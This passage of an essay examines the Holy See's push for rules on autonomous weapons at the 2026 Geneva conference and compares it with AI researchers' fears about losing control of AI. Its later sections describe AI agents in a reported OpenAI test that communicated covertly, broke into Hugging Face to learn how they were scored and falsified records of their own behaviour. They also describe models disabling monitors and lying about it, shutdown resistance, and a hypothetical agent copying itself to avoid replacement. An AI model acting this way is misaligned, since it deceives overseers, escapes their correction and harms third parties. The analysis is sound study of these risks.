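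The case for relying on existing law is stronger than campaigners usually admit. Distinction and proportionality are general rules, so they already cover weapons that nobody has invented yet. A specific ban might rest on 2026 assumptions that later prove wrong. If engineers built a system in 2040 that recognised surrender more reliably than any soldier, a treaty against weapons that target people would still forbid it. India added that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede civilian research. The Holy See partly agreed, saying in its paper that AI can help protect civilians, give early warning and verify arms control agreements.

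But general rules leave a lot for each army to settle alone. IHL already applied to landmines and blinding lasers, and governments still found it useful to write specific rules about them. Austria warned that without legal clarity there would be myriad national interpretations. If each state also decides what counts as control, as Russia wants, a government can declare a 20-second approval sufficient and nobody can show that it has broken a rule. The cuts to the GGE's text also weaken the opponents' position, because a government that thinks existing law is adequate should have little to fear from a sentence that restates it. The opponents could reply that new wording might change an old rule, but careful drafting could prevent that. If they disagree about what the old rule means, the law is less clear than they claim.

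The United States has also argued that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, it gave examples such as self-disabling munitions, software that helps commanders notice civilians, and weapons that find their targets more precisely. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

Some of these benefits do not require a machine to choose the target. A shell with a fuse that disables it after ten minutes is safer for farmers whether a person or a machine aimed it. Precision also does not ensure correct identification. A missile could always land within a metre of the building it selects and still select the wrong building 5 per cent of the time, and better guidance would not reduce that error. If machines also became better than people at identifying targets, the American argument would be much harder to answer. In *Pope Leo's First AI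 Encyclical*, a commentary on the encyclical, one participant hopes that the Church will look for principles that minimise actual harm, while another expects it to keep its principle, since it rarely gives one up for practical results. The second participant is probably right about the Church, but this prediction gives a defence minister no reason to adopt the same principle.

Jamming gives armies a more immediate reason to want autonomy. Suppose a brigade sends out 100 drones, the enemy cuts the link to 60 of them, and half of those that can finish an attack hit their targets. If every drone needs a pilot, the brigade gets 20 hits. If the drones can finish by themselves, it gets 50, which would take 250 piloted drones. For a country short of soldiers and money, this could decide whether it holds a town. CFR's *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* cites Ukraine, which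 has used AI in its weapons to defend itself against Russia, and says few people would deny such drones to a nation fighting for survival.

Most of this advantage comes from letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a pilot has already chosen. A rule against weapons that select people could allow this. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed but limit the drones' range and can snag. The ICRC's proposal would even let a drone search for tanks or jamming stations without a pilot. It would ban drones that hunt infantry on their own, which would put a country facing large numbers of infantry at a disadvantage. The Holy See's moratorium would be harder for Ukraine to accept, because it would also freeze autonomous weapons that attack only tanks.

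Opponents also point to attacks that come too fast for a person to respond. This argument works well for missile defence, which neither the ICRC's ban nor the permanent ban the Holy See proposed would clearly prevent. It works less well for attacks on people. A patrol that meets enemy soldiers at close range may gain a few seconds from a machine that fires by itself, but an enemy soldier might drop his rifle in those seconds. The Holy See said in its paper that speed must not become the supreme criterion, and anyone who agrees has to accept that some soldiers may die because their side waited.

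### An instrument by 2028

The conference ended on the morning of 21 November, after its scheduled close. The parties agreed to develop an instrument within the next two years, according to Avvenire's *A Ginevra un'Intesa di facciata sui killer robot* (2026). They did not agree on what kind. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said states would later decide whether it should be legally binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two.

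More than 95 states had spoken in favour of a treaty during the week. In the final hours, Avvenire reported, a few countries weakened the mandate by leaving the legal status uncertain. The negotiations took place behind closed doors, and Russian protests against outside observers caused delays. Before the conference, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova had called bans premature and wanted to settle organisational matters first, according to HeadTopics' *UN Geneva Conference Deliberates on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Regulations* (2026).

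Thöni considered it an important step that the main military powers had agreed to work on an instrument at all. This did go further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of one. But the parties again left its legal nature open, as they had in 2023, so states that oppose binding rules conceded nothing on that question. The two years also suit governments that want time. The American delegation had said in September that the work would almost certainly need a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and subgroups on technical questions, but Austria had said that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing.

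The new talks will also largely set aside the Holy See's prior question. Thöni said the talks should clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate. A weapon that complied with IHL would then fall into the second group, and the Holy See would have to persuade governments that it belongs in the first. The moratorium has also become a bigger request. If it began now and lasted until a treaty entered into force, armies would have to wait until at least 2028, and probably years longer while governments ratified the treaty.

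### How much the Holy See changed

Very little of the outcome can be traced to the Holy See. The conference did not adopt the moratorium or the international AI body that the Holy See had proposed, and the GGE's final text omits the ethical considerations that Archbishop Balestrero had asked the group to examine. The demand for human control survived, but Article 36 had introduced that phrase to the debate before Archbishop Tomasi's first statement. The position paper is dated one day before the conference was scheduled to end, which was late to change many governments' instructions.

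The Holy See does not seem to have organised other states either. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on the GGE's work on behalf of 44 states, and the Holy See is not among the sponsors. It may have preferred to speak for itself. The sponsors include many countries with large Catholic populations, such as Mexico, Peru and Portugal, though not Poland, and they also include Sweden, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Latin American governments may have listened to the popes. They may also favour limits because few of them build such weapons, and the list does not show which reason mattered more.

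The Holy See's clearest effect is on campaigners, who quote the popes to governments. Human Rights Watch used the encyclical in May 2026 to press for regulation. After the conference, Francesco Vignarca of the Italian Network for Peace and Disarmament called the weakened mandate irresponsible and contrary to what Leo had hoped for in *Magnifica humanitas*. Both organisations already wanted a treaty, so these examples show that the Holy See has given them useful language, but they offer little evidence of whether it has changed anyone's mind. The Holy See has had no visible success with Washington. President Trump called Leo "terrible for Foreign Policy" after the pope criticised the war in Iran, according to IBTimes UK.

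As a full party to the treaty, the Holy See had a right to take part when the conference excluded outside observers, so it could raise the moral objection where campaigners could not. It could also have blocked the final mandate, but that would have hurt the governments that wanted a stronger text and pleased those that wanted none.

### The landmine and cluster munition precedents

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments have done twice before for other weapons. In October 1996, five months after the CCW had agreed only on tighter rules for landmines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and signed it in December 1997. The Holy See supported the ban and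 was among the first to ratify it, but Canada and a group of mostly small and medium-sized states led the process, together with campaigners.

The Holy See played a larger part in the treaty on cluster munitions. In June 2006, Tomasi's *U.N. Meeting on Excessive Conventional Weapons* renewed the Holy See's call for a moratorium within the CCW. When the review conference that November failed to agree on negotiations, Norway started a separate process. The Holy See joined Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru in the core group that steered it. Governments adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008, and the Holy See signed and ratified it on 3 December, the day it opened for signature. A state without an army can therefore help run a disarmament negotiation if other governments are willing to work with it outside the CCW.

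Many states are not yet willing to move the talks to another forum. South Africa, South Korea and India warned against it at the September meeting, though South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate. Russia called other forums counterproductive. Singapore's delegate said a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out. Panama suggested a less drastic route through Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. That would get around a refusal to start negotiations, but the parties would probably still adopt any protocol by consensus, so a single state could block it.

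If all of the 95 states that supported a treaty in November are parties to the CCW, they would have the two-thirds majority that the Oslo rules of 1997 required, so the number of supporters is not the main obstacle. The landmine campaign also had victims whom the public could see. Landmines and other explosive ordnance still kill or injure one person every hour, according to a UN estimate cited by LiCAS News. LiCAS News also reports that Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, speaking for the Holy See, directly compared mines to weapons without proper human control. The comparison is apt, since neither lets a person reconsider before the victim dies. But the Holy See wants governments to act before autonomous weapons have caused comparable suffering, so the case for leaving the CCW has to rest more on predictions.

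The earlier treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had mixed results. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. Most of the world's states did give up anti-personnel mines and destroyed tens of millions of them, and trade in the mines nearly stopped. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began withdrawing from the Ottawa treaty on mines because they feared a Russian attack, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. Governments with that fear would find a treaty on autonomous weapons harder to accept, because armies now expect drones to be central to their next war, whereas many generals thought they could do without landmines, which were old and cheap.

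## Whether this is a concern about losing control of AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons would stop governments from handing certain decisions to machines. Many AI researchers are more afraid of an AI system that people can no longer correct or switch off, which no government would choose. Both the researchers and the Holy See ask for human control, but no theologian or AI researcher seems to have argued in any detail about whether they want the same thing. Readers have to infer the answer from what the researchers and the Holy See have written about their own concerns.

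### What AI researchers mean by loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) limits the term "loss of control" to general-purpose AI systems, and to cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the worry about losing control of AI in the 1950s and 1960s, long before these models existed.

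People could lose control of an AI system only under three conditions. The system must have the abilities needed to undermine human control, such as making long plans, deceiving people, evading monitors and copying itself to other computers. It must tend to use these abilities against people's intentions. People must also have put it somewhere it can do harm. For example, a program that manages cloud computers might obtain more machines for itself, which a customer-service chatbot could not do.

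Researchers call a system misaligned if its goals conflict with what people intend, which can happen without anyone programming the conflict. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot in a computer game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot, which in training looked the same as learning to collect the coin. Designers can also set a goal that only approximates what they want. In another experiment, training a system on people's feedback made it better at convincing them that its answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate.

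Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some think it could plausibly end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of a loss of control. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it, but models that behaved this way usually failed at something basic or got caught.

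### An obedient weapon and an escaped program

Suppose a commander has a drone that always does what she intends. She sends it into a wood held by enemy infantry. It attacks only the men she would have attacked herself, spares the wounded and anyone surrendering, and returns when she calls it. By the researchers' definition, she has not lost control. Using the drone still violates the Holy See's principle, because nobody considered any of the men individually before it shot them or had a real opportunity to refuse the shot.

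The Holy See objects to delegating decisions about lethal force to machines at all, so making a drone more obedient would not meet its objection. It also argued in 2015 that no program can guarantee an armed robot's obedience, but its objection to delegation does not depend on that argument.

Suppose a shipping company uses an AI agent to book berths for its vessels and plans to replace it at the end of the month, when some bookings will still be unfinished. The agent copies itself to computers it rents under invented names and continues booking. The company's engineers delete forty copies but cannot tell how many remain, and if the copies can earn money and rent more computers, the company may never get rid of them. The company has lost control of the agent, even though nobody has died and booking berths is an appropriate task for a machine. A treaty that met every demand in the Holy See's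 position paper would not apply to this case.

A milder incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their tasks.

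Nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target or asked the agents to choose one, so the breach was not delegation in the Holy See's sense. It also does not meet the researchers' definition of loss of control, because the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such emergencies, limits the definition to catastrophic or existential cases, which would exclude the breach even more clearly. But the breach does show some elements of a loss of control, because the agents found an unauthorised way to act together and used it against a real company.

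OpenAI's staff could have intervened earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. They had the freedom to refuse that the Holy See wants for anyone who authorises an attack, but it did not help, presumably because they did not realise what the agents might do next.

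### Where the two concerns meet

The Holy See's first proposal for a ban, in 2015, was closer to the researchers' concern than its later proposals, because Archbishop Tomasi aimed it at armed machines that might escape control. Its 2021 warning that self-learning weapons might "deviate" fits the researchers' idea of misalignment, and so does the example of the swarm that burns a bus to trap a launcher. A weapon could also repeat the mistake in the coin experiment. If its makers trained it where enemy tanks always stood on roads, it might learn to attack whatever is on a road.

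Norbert Wiener had already connected war with loss of control in a 1960 *Science* article on the consequences of automation. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In one of his examples, a machine learns strategy from war games. If the scoring of the games does not match what the country wants, he wrote, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The Holy See makes a narrower version of this argument about unpredictable weapons, concerning what a commander can know before a single attack.

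Leo XIV's worry about speed suggests another way to lose control, in which every machine follows its owner's instructions but nobody controls the result. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for the same biology book. One program set its price just below the other's, and the second set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. The prices doubled about every three rounds, until a copy was listed at more than 23 million dollars. Armed drones that return each other's fire could escalate a conflict in a similar way. The booksellers regained control as soon as somebody noticed. Two governments could also order their drones to stop, but many people might already be dead, and each government might be under pressure to retaliate.

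The Holy See's demand that controls survive jamming resembles the precautions that researchers recommend for AI systems they do not fully trust. People may be unable to stop a misaligned system by ordering it to, just as they may be unable to reach a jammed drone, so they have to rely on limits set beforehand. Bengio and colleagues list access and permissions among the things that determine how much harm a system could do. The Holy See's 2016 condition that a robot operate in a closed and fully known environment is a stricter version of the same precaution. But people can be wrong about how closed an environment is. OpenAI ran its agents in separate compartments, but the agents could all install software from the same internal store, and they used it to leave messages for one another.

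Delegating decisions to AI can also gradually become a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they no longer control the outcome. They leave the passive kind out of their main account. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, loss of control could also result from people deliberately releasing systems that act largely on their own, or from AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence.

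An army could lose control in this gradual way, through a series of delegations that each look reasonable. Suppose it comes to rely on twenty people with the Maven software for work that once took two thousand, and moves the rest to other jobs. Five years later, in the middle of a war, it discovers that the software is unreliable. Any officer can still refuse any recommendation, but the army as a whole cannot give up the software without finding and training nearly two thousand people while it fights, which would be extremely difficult.

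Francis came close to making this argument at the G7, when he warned about people losing the ability to make decisions about their own lives. The Holy See's diplomats do not seem to have developed it. It could help them in Geneva, because even a government that does not care about its enemies' dignity has reason to fear becoming dependent on software.

### Where they part

The safeguards in the Holy See's position paper assume that a machine may fail but will not work against them. The paper relies on operational logs and system records, for example, to support accountability. METR found that OpenAI's agents had extensively researched how to falsify or delete records of their own behaviour. About 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, though all those it saw were small. If a targeting system could falsify records on a larger scale, an investigator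 might read that an officer had studied each target for ten minutes when nobody had looked at any of them.

The off switch that the Holy See demanded in 2016 has the same weakness, because it helps only if the machine does not interfere with it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers now study resistance to shutdown as a warning sign. In its texts on weapons, the Holy See warns about machines that make mistakes, stray from their tasks or get hacked, but it does not discuss machines that deceive their users or resist correction.

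A treaty on the weapons of the past thirty years hardly needs to address losing control of AI. The Harpy cannot deceive its operators, and even if it went astray, it would fall outside the researchers' definition because it is not a general-purpose system. This argument is getting weaker as the Pentagon brings commercial general-purpose models into the armed forces and develops AI agents for attacking targets. If such an agent chose whom to kill and hid what it was doing, both the Holy See and the researchers would have reason to object.

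The two concerns also call for different remedies, and progress on one could make the other worse. Researchers are trying to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. If they succeed, armies will be able to buy drones that reliably obey orders, and this reliability will make the drones much more attractive. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would then no longer apply, while the Holy See's would become more urgent. Even if the Holy See got everything it wants in Geneva, a laboratory could still lose control of a system it had built to write software.

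The British computer scientist Stuart Russell has campaigned on both autonomous weapons and the risk of losing control of AI, and he treats them separately. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) discusses autonomous weapons in a chapter on the misuse of AI, and the next chapter covers the danger of machines more capable than people. His main fear about the weapons is that a few people could launch enough of them to kill on a mass scale, which assumes that the weapons work as those people intend.

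A ban could still limit the damage from a loss of control. It would remove one of the three conditions, the opportunity to do harm, in the field where the harm could be deadliest. An AI system without authority to fire would have to take that authority before it could do harm with weapons. This is possible, since the agents in July obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, but it would be an additional obstacle. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control therefore has a good reason to support the Holy See's campaign without sharing its moral argument.

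### Which Catholic statement comes closest

The popes and their diplomats have also spoken about control of AI outside the talks on autonomous weapons. The Vatican's 2025 note arguably comes closest to addressing the researchers' concern because it mentions existential risk, but it ranked that danger below deliberate misuse and did not explain how a machine might escape its makers.

*Magnifica humanitas* has more authority. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) quotes Leo as explaining that disarming AI means "preventing it from dominating humanity". He was probably thinking of the people who compete to control AI, because he also wrote that disarming it means freeing it from the mentality of "armed" competition, although the first phrase on its own could describe machines taking over. Leo did not describe losing control of AI, but the passage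 still bears on the researchers' concern because he condemned a possible cause. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to pressure those who deploy AI to spend less on safeguards.

Leo's remark about nearly ungovernable weapons at the encyclical's presentation, which OSV News reported, was also ambiguous. He did not say whether the weapons had become nearly impossible for operators to control or for parliaments to regulate.

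In September 2026, according to IBTimes UK, Pope Leo told reporters on the papal plane that people should take experts' concerns about the risks of AI seriously, and that these concerns were not "fake news". President Trump has called such warnings a hoax. Leo's remark is his plainest support for the experts, but an answer to journalists has little teaching authority, and as reported, he did not say which risks he meant.

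In May 2026 the Holy See issued a statement on AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be hardest to reverse. But a program that recommends a launch because of a false alarm is doing its job with bad data, not escaping human control. The remedy is a person like Stanislav Petrov who has the time and freedom to disbelieve the program. The nuclear question therefore belongs with the weapons campaign rather than with concerns about losing control of AI.

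The best candidate for a statement of this concern is probably Leo's address to AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. The Pontifical Academy for Life had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists among the participants Stuart Russell and the institute's chairman, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had both warned publicly about loss of control for years.

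Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, offered five considerations, beginning with the claim that nothing about the future of AI is predetermined. He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He added that people have a responsibility to guide and change the applications of AI and, when necessary, to reject them. These remarks apply equally to drones and to the shipping company's agent.

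Leo discussed weapons separately from uncontrollable systems, under the heading that people must never delegate certain decisions. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. This extends the campaign's principle from killing to liberty. The English version mentions a person placed on a "target list", while the Vatican's Italian text has a list of suspects, which would cover ordinary police work too. The separate headings may mean that Leo also regards uncontrollable systems and forbidden delegation as two concerns, though he could have divided a short speech this way for convenience.

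Leo said only one sentence about powerful systems, and it concerns their consequences. The booksellers' programs had consequences that nobody controlled, although each program did what its owner told it to. Leo did not mention deception or resistance to shutdown, and he gave none of the position paper's detail about what a person in control must know and be able to do. Even so, he objected to AI systems because people might be unable to control what they do, whether or not they were armed. Tomasi's 2015 proposal explicitly mentioned loss of control, but only for weapons, and the campaign has since relied mainly on other reasons. The October address is therefore closer to the researchers' fear than the campaign now is.

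### Tools, not persons

In the same address, Leo told the researchers that machines are tools, not persons. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* quotes him as saying that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and do not know from within what love or responsibility mean. He was arguing against giving them rights or legal personhood, which he thought could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

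This premise could weaken concern about control, because tools do not normally work against their owners. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will look for danger in the people who use it, as the Vatican did when it put misuse first in its 2025 note. Someone who accepts the premise might also dismiss talk of deceptive machines as confused, reasoning that only something with a mind can deceive.

But a loss of control does not require a machine with a mind. Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and they state that they make no assumption about whether AI systems are conscious. Doctors can lose control of an infection when the bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, even though bacteria do not plan. OpenAI's agents would have done the same damage to Hugging Face whether or not they experienced anything. Leo can therefore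 deny that machines have an inner life and still take the researchers' fear seriously.

His premise also strengthens the duty to keep control. A farmer who burns stubble is responsible if the fire spreads, so he should not light it unless he can contain it. Likewise, if an AI system cannot bear responsibility, the people who built and released it must answer even for what it did against their wishes. OpenAI could not excuse the July breach by blaming its agents. Legal personhood for AI might give companies that excuse, and victims might get nothing if the AI system had no money.

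Leo's premise also removes a moral objection to restricting AI systems or switching them off, because if machines are only tools, nobody wrongs them by doing so. Bengio and colleagues note that people are forming strong emotional attachments to AI systems, and that some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. Philosophers who think a future AI system might be conscious would dispute Leo's premise, and if they are right, it would be a much weaker reason for keeping control.

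People can fulfil a duty to keep control only if they know how. A farmer can cut a firebreak to contain a fire, but nobody yet has a method that would guarantee control over an AI system far more capable than its makers. Leo has said that people must sometimes reject applications of AI, and together these points suggest that nobody should build such a system until somebody has found a method. Leo has not drawn that conclusion and instead asked for effective international institutions, which he considered perhaps the most urgent need.

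Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* quotes the tasks the pope had in mind for these institutions, including shared standards, independent oversight and "appropriate remedies for any harm caused". A remedy can help someone whom a biased program has put on the wrong list, but it would come too late after an irreversible loss of control. The institutions would therefore also need the power to stop a system before its makers released it.
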